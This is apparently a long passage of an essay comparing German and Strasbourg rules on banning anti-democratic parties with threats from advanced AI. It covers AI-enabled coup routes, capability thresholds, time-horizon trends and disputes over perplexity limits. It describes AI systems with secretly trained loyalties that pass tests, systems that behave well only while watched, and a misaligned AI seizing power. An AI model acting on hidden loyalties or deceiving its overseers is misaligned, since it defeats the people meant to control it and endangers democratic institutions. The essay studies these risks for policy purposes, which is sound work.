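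The judges reasoned that democracy depends more on its parties than on any particular association, so only the dissolution of a party calls for the strictest scrutiny. They added that a state may act against a movement before the danger to democracy is sufficiently imminent, if the movement has begun to take concrete steps in public life towards a policy incompatible with the Convention. The marches were such steps, and they harmed Roma villagers immediately, whether or not Jobbik ever governed.

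Hungary took no action against Jobbik itself, and in April 2010, four months after the final Hungarian ruling, the party entered parliament with about 17% of the vote. The measure failed to keep an extremist party small, but this does not count against it if the aim was to protect villagers from intimidation.

### Restrictions that grow with power

Stefan Rummens and Koen Abts turned the idea of graded measures into a general theory in *Defending Democracy* (2010). They picture politics as concentric circles, with open public debate on the outside and binding decisions at the centre. They argue that extremists should have wide freedom in the outer circles, where other citizens can answer them and take up the grievances behind their support, and that tolerance should shrink as they approach the centre. Other parties should refuse to govern with them (a *cordon sanitaire*). Harder legal measures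 are for extremists who threaten to reach power anyway.

This helps explain why Turkey could dissolve its largest party while Germany could not ban a tiny one. In Rummens and Abts's model, a democracy resists its enemies more strongly as they get closer to power. The *cordon sanitaire* also has practical advantages, since it needs no court, takes effect at once and leaves every voter's choice on the ballot. But it lasts only as long as the other parties keep to it, and in Saxony-Anhalt three deputies voting in secret could break it.

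German funding law does not fit Rummens and Abts's model well. The only party to have lost its funding under Article 21(3), Die Heimat, was nowhere near power. The model also shares a weakness with the imminence test, because it reserves the strongest measures for when they are hardest to enforce.

### When mild measures go wrong

Officials may use mild measures with less care because each one does limited harm. In August 2026 Hans-Jürgen Papier, the former president of the Constitutional Court, warned of a "small party ban" after AfD candidates were excluded from mayoral and district administrator elections in Lower Saxony (*Ex-Verfassungsrichter warnt vor kleinem Parteiverbot der AfD* (2026)). His concern is serious because if lower authorities can keep a party's candidates off enough ballots, they can get around the party privilege without six judges ever agreeing that the party is unconstitutional.

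Observing a party can have similar side effects. Brandenburg used a finding meant to inform the state as a reason to ban AfD advertising in schools, although the evidence had met only the standard for observing the party.

The AfD presents these measures as persecution. In its leaflet, it calls observation an unlawful interference in free competition between parties. The party has grown during years of observation, but it is impossible to tell whether it would have grown more or less without being observed.

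Early measures also warn a party that the state is collecting evidence. Hanschmann and Lemken describe how the AfD tries to remain politically effective while avoiding the sanctions of militant democracy. In 2025, for instance, it set up a youth organisation inside the party to replace a legally separate one, which an interior minister could have banned as an association. Such a measure has worked if the party becomes more moderate under pressure, but if it only becomes more careful about what it says in public, the state will find it harder to prove the party's aims later.

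Cutting off state funding can also fail simply because the party has other money. German law caps a party's state subsidy at the amount it raises itself, so an exclusion can remove at most half of its income. Exclusion does not affect the funds that parliaments pay to their parliamentary groups, which matter a great deal to a party as large as the AfD. Supporters might also donate more in response. The measure was almost symbolic against Die Heimat, and it would burden the AfD without stopping it.

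Trying the measures one after another would also take time. At the pace of the two NPD cases, a funding exclusion followed by a ban would take more than seven years, not counting the time to prepare either application. The Nazi party went from 2.6% of the vote to the chancellorship in less than five years. German law does not require the state to start with the mildest measure, so a government facing a party that grows this fast could apply for a ban while the intelligence service is still observing it.

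## Threats that rest on AI capability instead of popular support

The courts have measured a party's power largely by the number of its supporters, such as the NPD's members or Refah's voters. These counts are good evidence because taking and holding power in a modern state has always required many people to cooperate.

A party needs voters to win power legally. A group that stages a coup needs some soldiers to fight for it and most others to stay in their barracks. Whoever takes over then needs officials to run the ministries and police to enforce orders. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed a new government, which collapsed within days because workers across the country went on strike and many civil servants refused to serve it.

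Votes are only one kind of cooperation, and they do not always determine who holds power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the 1973 coup in Chile. President Salvador Allende's coalition won 44% of the vote that March, but he could do little when the armed forces turned against him in September. The German list of factors allows for such cases because judges also consider a party's alliances, offices and methods.

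The need for cooperation protects democracy because people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that if a government antagonises its own security forces too much, they may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. The need for cooperation also gives democracies warning, because recruiting thousands of people takes years and leaves traces. A party holds rallies and stands in elections, and some of the people it approaches will talk to the police.

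### How AI could replace human cooperation

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could make much of this cooperation unnecessary. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy. The report is about people who use AI to stage a coup, and AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) describes Davidson's recent work the same way. The report sets out three routes to such a coup.

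One such threat is that a head of government or military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Today, if a president orders the army to close parliament, officers may refuse. An automated force designed simply to obey would carry out the order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots and uses them to suppress uprisings. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government.

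Another route is hidden loyalty, in which the people who build an AI system secretly train it to serve them. The system would behave normally in tests, the army or a ministry would install it in good faith, and it would act for its makers only when they needed it. The plotters would not have to win over any officers, because the state would already be using a system that served them.

The remaining route is exclusive access to superior capabilities. A few people in a company or government might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on companies' internal use of AI, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without oversight, they could begin to use it for their own ends. An ordinary coup needs many conspirators,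 any of whom might expose it, but a coup that relied on such a system might need only a handful.

In spring 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post from that May, argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption. Coups have succeeded with very few troops when they were well timed and met no resistance. A group that could disable key networks at the right moment might not need many troops either.

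This argument is more convincing about disruption than about taking power. Plotters can hack an army's autonomous weapons only once the army has deployed them widely. A group that had paralysed the ministries would still have to govern through officials and police officers, who could refuse to cooperate. The argument gets stronger as a state automates more jobs in the army, the police and the administration.

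Developers can try to train AI systems to refuse illegitimate orders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes the passage in which Claude is asked to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If the training works, this would restore some of the old protection. But a developer who wanted an obedient system could leave the passage out, and a system with a hidden loyalty would give the same reassuring answers in tests as one that would really refuse.

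### Who would hold the power?

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 academic papers and listed loss of control over AI separately from the concentration of power in the people who control it. Power could therefore be held by an AI system itself, a company that controls one, or a government that does.

The leaders of an AI company could use its technology to threaten a democracy without popular support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that AI companies are the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. They control large data centres, train the most advanced models and know best how to use them. Some are also in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to influence. Amodei runs such a company, so he has little to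 gain from exaggerating this danger. A company is still subject to a state that can inspect it, prosecute its managers and cut off its power supply.

If the government is the threat, the bodies that would normally intervene may be under its control. German party law has the same weakness, since a governing party is unlikely to apply for a ban on itself. AI would make the problem worse if it replaced the officials and soldiers who might have refused to cooperate.

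The third possible holder is an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. In an early experiment, somebody instructed an agent called ChaosGPT to cause harm, and it achieved nothing. A much more capable agent might steal money by hacking, as North Korea has done, and take control of robots to act in the physical world. Such a system has no voters and no political rights under present law, so stopping it does not raise the main objection to party bans. The difficulty is practical, because a court order has no effect on copies of the system that nobody can find.

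These threats can also combine. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who attempt such a coup have to trust their AI systems with the power they seize. They cannot easily use other people to check those systems, so their attempt would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

### The German factors, one by one

No court has applied the potentiality test to AI. The comparison in this table is the author's own attempt to identify what would replace each factor that the German judges considered in the NPD case.

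| Factor for a party | Nearest counterpart for AI | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members, and whether the number is rising | Deployed AI agents and computing power | The same machines can serve customers or a plot |
| Organisation and campaigning | Agents' ability to work together on long tasks | Often only the operator can see it |
| Money | Money for chips and electricity | High spending is normal in the industry |
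| Election results | None | |
| Publications and reach | People who rely on the system | Using a product does not mean supporting its maker |
| Alliances and public offices | Access to state or military systems | Hackers can get access without anyone's consent |
| Methods | Concealment, evasion of the law, force | Companies also keep secrets for ordinary reasons |

AI agents resemble party members because they do the work. But an operator can start or stop thousands of them in an afternoon, so their number on any given day is a poor guide to the long-term trend. Party members also choose to join and can each change their minds, whereas copies of one model do not join out of conviction and may all behave the same way. Computing power is the better measure, because data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide. Even so, capability can grow without new hardware, because a better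 model can do more with the same chips.

Threats that rest on AI capability have no equivalent of election results. This would be a serious problem for courts, because elections produce public figures on fixed dates, and all sides accept them as a measure of strength. The number of users does not show how many people want the company to govern, since someone may use a chatbot only for help with a tax return. Users matter more as an audience that the company could influence, like the readers of a party newspaper. AI systems can be tested for ability, but the developer often runs the tests and decides when to publish the results.

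The test of whether a party has allies is easier to apply to AI. An AI company is as isolated as the NPD was if no army, ministry or power grid depends on its systems. Contracts record much of this dependence, so a court or regulator could examine it without guessing at anyone's intentions. But AI may make isolation less of an obstacle. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI could help armed groups find partners with complementary abilities, and could let states do without the networks of trusted people abroad that normally take decades to build. A group that would once have failed for lack of allies might then succeed without any coalition talks that could alert others.

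The most useful evidence would probably concern a developer's methods, such as hiding a system's abilities from inspectors, secretly training it to obey one person, or switching off the records of what it does. The Federal Constitutional Court already looks behind a party's professed aims, so German judges are used to drawing conclusions from concealment. They would still have to distinguish a plot from a business's ordinary efforts to protect its designs from competitors. Hiding a system's loyalty from the army that is about to install it is much stronger evidence than refusing to publish its training details.

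### Powerful without being hostile

Parties usually grow over several elections, but an AI system's abilities can improve sharply from one version to the next, and a company can use the new version internally before outsiders know it exists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that an AI takeover might give few detectable signs and then proceed too fast for anyone to prepare.

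A democracy may therefore have very little time to act, and it has none if the first clear evidence is the attempt itself. Slow legislatures make this worse, though Amodei concedes in an essay on AI policy that they are often slow for good reason, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily.

The imminence test is also hard to apply to a company, because a company faces no scheduled event like the general election that Refah might have won. The closest equivalent might be the day an army puts a new AI system in charge of its weapons, but that date helps only if the danger comes from that system and the army announces its plans.

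A more basic problem is that an actor's capability does not show what it aims to do. Both courts require an anti-democratic aim as well as a danger, because the aim distinguishes a dangerous party from one that is merely strong. A party with 45% of the vote and a democratic programme may be about to win an election, but that does not make it dangerous. The NPD had an anti-democratic aim but too little power to achieve it. A leading AI company may have the power but no such aim, and under the logic of party law that would be a complete defence. If judges dropped the requirement of an aim and kept only potentiality, they could ban every large party in the country, and the same rule would cover every leading AI developer.

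The forum post on Mythos gives an example of power without a hostile aim. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The post considers this responsible but objects that one private company was deciding which infrastructure deserved protection and whom to trust, without agreed rules or democratic accountability. Good intentions among Anthropic's leaders would not answer this objection, because their successors might have different ones, or a government might put pressure on them.

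Democracies have long dealt with such positions through rules that apply whatever the holder intends. Judges can enforce a term limit without finding that the president wants to become a dictator, and a competition authority can block a merger without alleging bad intent. These rules are a better model than party bans for dealing with threats from AI capability. They must be milder than bans, because they apply to people who have done nothing wrong.

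When an AI system itself is the threat, its aims are hard to determine. *Claude's Constitution* resembles a party programme in that it states what Anthropic intends. A court would start with such a text and then look at conduct. But a system may behave well only while its developers are watching. The Strasbourg judges faced a similar problem with Refah's year of moderation in government.

The German rules on attribution are more helpful. A party answers for an ordinary member's political acts if it approved or condoned them. By analogy, if one agent broke into a network against its developer's instructions, the break-in would not prove that the developer wants to seize power. The evidence against the developer would be stronger if it knew about repeated break-ins and let them continue. The state could order the developer to switch off the agent in either case, because stopping a dangerous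 machine does not depend on whose aim it was pursuing.

A hidden loyalty would fall outside the party test for another reason. The German judges allow a ban only when a party has taken its aims into the public sphere and acts on them, whereas conspirators who train an army's AI systems to obey them do nothing in public. The criminal law on treason and sabotage fits their case better than rules about parties.

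### Force never depended on size

The German judges treat a party's use of force as evidence that it could succeed, however small the party is. This part of the German test transfers best to threats from AI capability, because it applies even to an AI developer or a small group of plotters with no voters.

A group's use of force also helps show its aims. The Federal Constitutional Court counts the state's monopoly on force as part of the rule of law, and it may infer from a party's violence that the party rejects that monopoly. Likewise, a group that used AI agents to disable a parliament's computers during a vote would reveal a good deal about its intentions and abilities.

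The rule on an "atmosphere of fear" might also apply to AI-enabled threats. Suppose twenty people use AI agents to track every candidate for a district council, find their home addresses and send their families credible threats day and night. If candidates then withdraw, the group has damaged democracy in that district despite its small size. Records of what the agents did and who instructed them could supply the proof of responsibility that was missing in the NPD case, if the operators kept them and investigators could get them.

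A rule about force may apply too late. The SA's street fighting would have given a court years of evidence against the Nazi party, but a group with superior AI systems might have no reason to use force until it was ready to take power, and its first attack could be enough to succeed. The rule would then work better against clumsy or impatient groups than against careful ones.

### What it costs to act too early

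The simple model compares the risk a measure removes (*f* × *p* × *G*) with the harm it does (*C*). Pausing an AI model, unlike banning a party, silences no voters. A pause is also easier to reverse, because the developer can store the model and release it later, while a dissolved party loses its members and organisation. With a lower *C*, a smaller risk would justify action.

But a pause, unlike a party ban, can deprive people of medical advances, for example, or of tools for finding flaws in software. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits that a society gives up by restricting AI. If they are right, the losses from a pause are as uncertain as the gravity of the harm, and the formula cannot show that society would lose little by pausing early.

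Restrictions on AI can also limit political freedom. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the first draft of a 1995 US bill that would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. A ban on publishing AI models would likewise limit what researchers may share, so an early pause can restrict speech even though it doesn't limit voters' choices.

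A pause may also achieve little. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the techniques for building AI are well known, that rivals can match the most advanced systems within months, and that there is no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. If only one company pauses, the share of the risk removed (*f*) may therefore be close to zero. *f* would be closer to one if the danger came from a particular group's secret plans, since a competitor's system would not have the same plans.

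The greatest danger of a pause is that it strengthens someone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 2% chance of using its systems to seize power and the government has a 1% chance. The government then gains the authority to halt any company's models while it keeps using its own. The company's chance falls to 0.5%, but the government's rises to 3%. The total risk has grown from 3% to 3.5%, so *f* is negative and the measure does harm even if it has no other drawbacks. In a country with strong courts, the government's chance might hardly rise, and the same pause would then be worthwhile.

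The German party privilege, which leaves the decision on a ban to a court, is a useful precaution here, though applying it to AI is again the author's own suggestion. A government with the power to pause AI systems could be tempted to use it against a company that supports the opposition or refuses to build surveillance tools. Leaving the decision to an independent body could limit this danger, but that body would have to decide much faster than the German court did in the NPD case.

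### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that early restriction is the right approach. They regard AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually through society while people remain in control of important decisions. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a speculative risk. By this they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Astronomers faced this kind of uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would probably not remove the uncertainty.

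They also reject attempts to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because many similar accidents have happened, but there is no comparable record for AI. Their political objection is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A German judge might object to the lack of evidence, since potentiality requires specific and weighty indications, and a general theory about future machines does not provide them.

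Instead, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover. Their examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better defences for hospitals and power grids, and a free press. In the 2026 essay they point to computer worms, which caused billions of dollars in damage. People responded by improving browsers and operating systems and paying researchers to report flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers.

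Resilience against a coup would mean keeping enough people in positions where their refusal matters. An army could require human officers to confirm any order to use force inside the country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could build hidden loyalties into all of them. They also want developers to audit systems for such loyalties and to share access to their most capable models more widely.

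Unlike party bans, such measures do not require anyone to decide who the enemies of democracy are. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman object to militant democracy because it does require that decision. A rule that no single supplier may equip the whole army works the same way against a scheming executive, a power-hungry minister and a faulty machine. Mistakes also do less harm, because a society that prepares for a coup that never comes has spent money but has not dissolved anyone's party.

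The case is weaker where it relies on AI spreading slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. By 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, which is where someone would plant a hidden loyalty. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system in less important roles before trusting it with more important ones. Such tests would catch a system that misunderstands its instructions but not one trained to deceive. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, and regard it as an engineering problem that AI can also help to detect.

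Resilience also depends on someone being able and willing to defend the institutions. A hospital's defenses against hackers do little to stop a president whose automated forces already control the capital. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy more important concerns than a machine takeover. This is one reason they oppose restrictions that leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

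Some measures help against one threat and make another worse. If anyone can download powerful models, no company or government has exclusive access, but more people could release a dangerous agent. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while being ready to change course. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their first essay, rejects their picture of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because a society facing an unusually powerful technology cannot risk slowing down its own defences.

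According to the 2026 essay, restrictions need the strongest justification when they respond to anticipated harm, burden people who are not responsible for it, and bypass normal democratic procedures. Pausing a model by emergency decree because somebody might misuse it would meet all three conditions. Shutting down an AI system that is already attacking a power grid would meet the first condition only in part, if at all, and a court could order the shutdown under ordinary law.

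Kapoor and Narayanan object much less to voluntary checks before a model's release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They also accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems may help in the short run, but they expect similar capabilities to become widely available within a few months. That delay is useful if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems, and in Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose who got this head start.

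## Capability thresholds as rules for when to act

Term limits and merger rules bind people who have done nothing wrong, and capability thresholds apply the same idea to AI. A capability threshold is a level of ability, or of a proxy for it, at which an AI system becomes subject to duties or restrictions. Whoever writes one must choose what to measure, such as whether a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They must also specify what happens when a model reaches the threshold, from notifying a regulator to halting work on the model, and someone has to do the measuring.

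A capability threshold can apply without proof that the developer wants to seize power. In a case against the AfD, the party's aims would be hardest to prove, so leaving aims out means that *E*, the date on which the evidence first suffices, comes much earlier. But a rule that ignores aims will mostly apply to developers who would never have done the feared harm. Acting against them is acting too early, which is defensible only if the first duties are light, like the mildest measures against parties.

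### Training compute in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's ability. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could seriously harm public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). By common estimates, only the largest models of 2023 had reached that level.

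A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The great advantage of counting operations is that a developer knows the number before the model exists, because it has to plan and pay for the computing. A regulator can therefore get a warning before there is any danger. Prosecutors had no comparable warning about Refah, because they could learn the party's strength only from each election.

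The figure only creates a presumption. The developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may add a smaller model whose abilities or impact are just as great. The Act's criteria for that decision include the number of registered users, so reach among the public still matters. A developer above the threshold has to show why the duties should not apply, whereas in a German ban case the applicant has to prove every condition.

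A threshold based on a count of operations also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A fixed threshold then misses models more capable than those it was meant to cover. The Commission can change the threshold, but somebody first has to notice that it no longer fits.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The leading AI companies have tried to name the dangerous abilities directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, their safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, and tie test results to decisions about development and release. One such ability is helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, counts 16 companies that signed safety commitments at a summit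 in Seoul in 2024.

Frameworks differ in what they require when a model reaches a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release for a "high" ability, and during development too for a "critical" one. Under Anthropic's policy from the same period, if a future model passed a certain threshold, Anthropic would have to set out the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and show how it had reduced them.

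Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once went further. From 2023 the company promised to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that one company's pause would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. In the simple model's terms, it thought *f*, the share of the risk that a pause would remove, was too small. That may be correct, but the promise was most valuable in the situation that led Anthropic to withdraw it, when abilities were growing fast and stopping had become expensive.

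The policy still contains thresholds, which Anthropic continues to revise. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a rule can be justified if it turns out to measure the wrong thing. Germany also changed its test for party bans, but judges made that change, not the NPD, the party facing a ban.

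### The evidence dilemma

Capability thresholds are supposed to solve a problem that the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". A panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the report for governments. The 2026 edition explains that AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

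The second half of the dilemma is acting too late. The first half, acting too early, differs a little from the usual worry about party bans. A court fears that it will dissolve a party that was never dangerous, whereas the report describes the risk of a measure that fails even if the danger is real. In the model, the court's mistake comes from a low *p*, the probability of harm, and the policymaker's from a low *f*. Either mistake burdens society with a measure that does little good.

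Refah's support rose publicly for years before Turkey acted. With AI, however, evidence may still be scarce when it is time to act, because nobody can test a model before it exists and only its developer can test it before outsiders get access.

Governments and companies set capability thresholds to agree on what test result would be alarming before anyone produces it, so that they need not debate the standard in a crisis. This works only if the tests are accurate, and Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected.

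### What happens during a 37-month case

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

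Germany's Constitutional Court took 37 months to decide the NPD case. If the trend held that long, the time horizon would double about ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase. The table shows the same calculation for the other two German cases. The last column uses the slower doubling time of about seven months, which METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

| Case | Length | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if it takes 7 months |
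|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Reich Party | 11 months | about 8 times | about 3 times |
| NPD | 37 months | about 1,200 times | about 39 times |
| KPD | 57 months | about 58,000 times | about 280 times |

At the faster rate, if a model could manage a 27-hour task when the case began, then by the time of the judgment its successors could manage a task that takes about 17 years of full-time work. An applicant who described the first model accurately would have told the judges very little about the AI systems in use when they ruled. By contrast, the NPD's share of the vote changed by only a few percentage points during its case.

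These figures are not a reliable forecast, because the trend may well not last through ten doublings and small errors in the doubling time compound. If the doubling time were 10% longer than METR estimates, growth over 37 months would be about 650 times; if it were 10% shorter, growth would be about 2,700 times.

The measurements are also less exact than the smooth curve makes them look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blog post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

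Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A law that set its threshold in hours would have to take this into account.

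Above all, the time horizon measures software work, not the power to overthrow a state. Plotters would also need access to weapons or ministries, and good judgment about when to strike. Models still have weak judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

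The comparison is therefore a reason against any procedure that takes three years to decide whether a particular system is dangerous, and most of the objections don't change that conclusion. Even the slower trend would produce a 39-fold increase during a case as long as the NPD's. The comparison is of little use, however, for predicting how dangerous AI will be in three years.

### Safe because it is weak

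In 2017 the NPD stayed legal because it was too weak to succeed. METR has reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's models. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Two months later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with this rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

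This has the form of a potentiality finding. The German judges did not trust the NPD's aims, and the reviewers could not establish the models' aims, but both groups were reassured because the party and the models lacked power.

Such a finding is valid only while the weakness lasts. By 2017 the NPD had been in decline for about ten years, so the judges could expect their assessment to hold for some time. The party is no stronger today. But AI models are improving, so an assessment of July's models is of little use for judging the next ones. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if people give it better tools or access to more important systems.

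METR's reviews of a different danger, that AI will take over AI research and speed it up beyond human control, show how quickly this can happen. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models was very low, because there was evidence that the model could not do the research. But it found that Anthropic's own report did not establish this. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

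In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk low, this time from the models as they stood in mid-July, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the current threshold only if it observes or expects improvement in its models' abilities at twice the rate of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, not just to more computing power. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

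Both views fit the measurements. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that abilities were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is two, in the middle of that range. A numerical threshold was supposed to be clearer than the German court's "specific and weighty indications", but the evidence was too imprecise to show whether the company had crossed it. Anyone writing such a rule therefore also has to specify who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive.

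### The dispute over perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that the whole industry limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* pieces that actually came next, then

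loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own record, measured on internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in the score can reflect a large gain in ability, so a limit would have to be precise.

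The measure has two advantages over counting operations. According to a comment in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of computing power, which perplexity captures but a compute threshold misses. A developer can also calculate perplexity before the later stages of training, when the model is not yet much use to anyone.

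Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable. It covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results, does not affect it. His example is two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which a limit on loss would have treated as equals. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a general index of capability and o1 scores 142.5.

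He also thinks the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. Companies' scores are not comparable now, since each company tests its models on its own code. A company that does its own testing could also choose harder text and appear further from the limit. Hogan similarly argued that parties can stay just short of a clear line.

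In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would achieve if everyone obeyed it. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall. If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would also have more reason to improve everything the limit did not cover.

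Halving the speed could still be worthwhile because it would leave twice as long to act between the first warning and the danger, which matters a great deal if the procedure is slow. But a single number will always leave something out. The German court avoided this by considering members, money, alliances and methods together, without fixed weights. That makes its test hard to game but also hard to predict. A combined test for AI could use computing power and perplexity as early warnings, and examine what the model can do before imposing severe measures.

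Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it.

### Who decides

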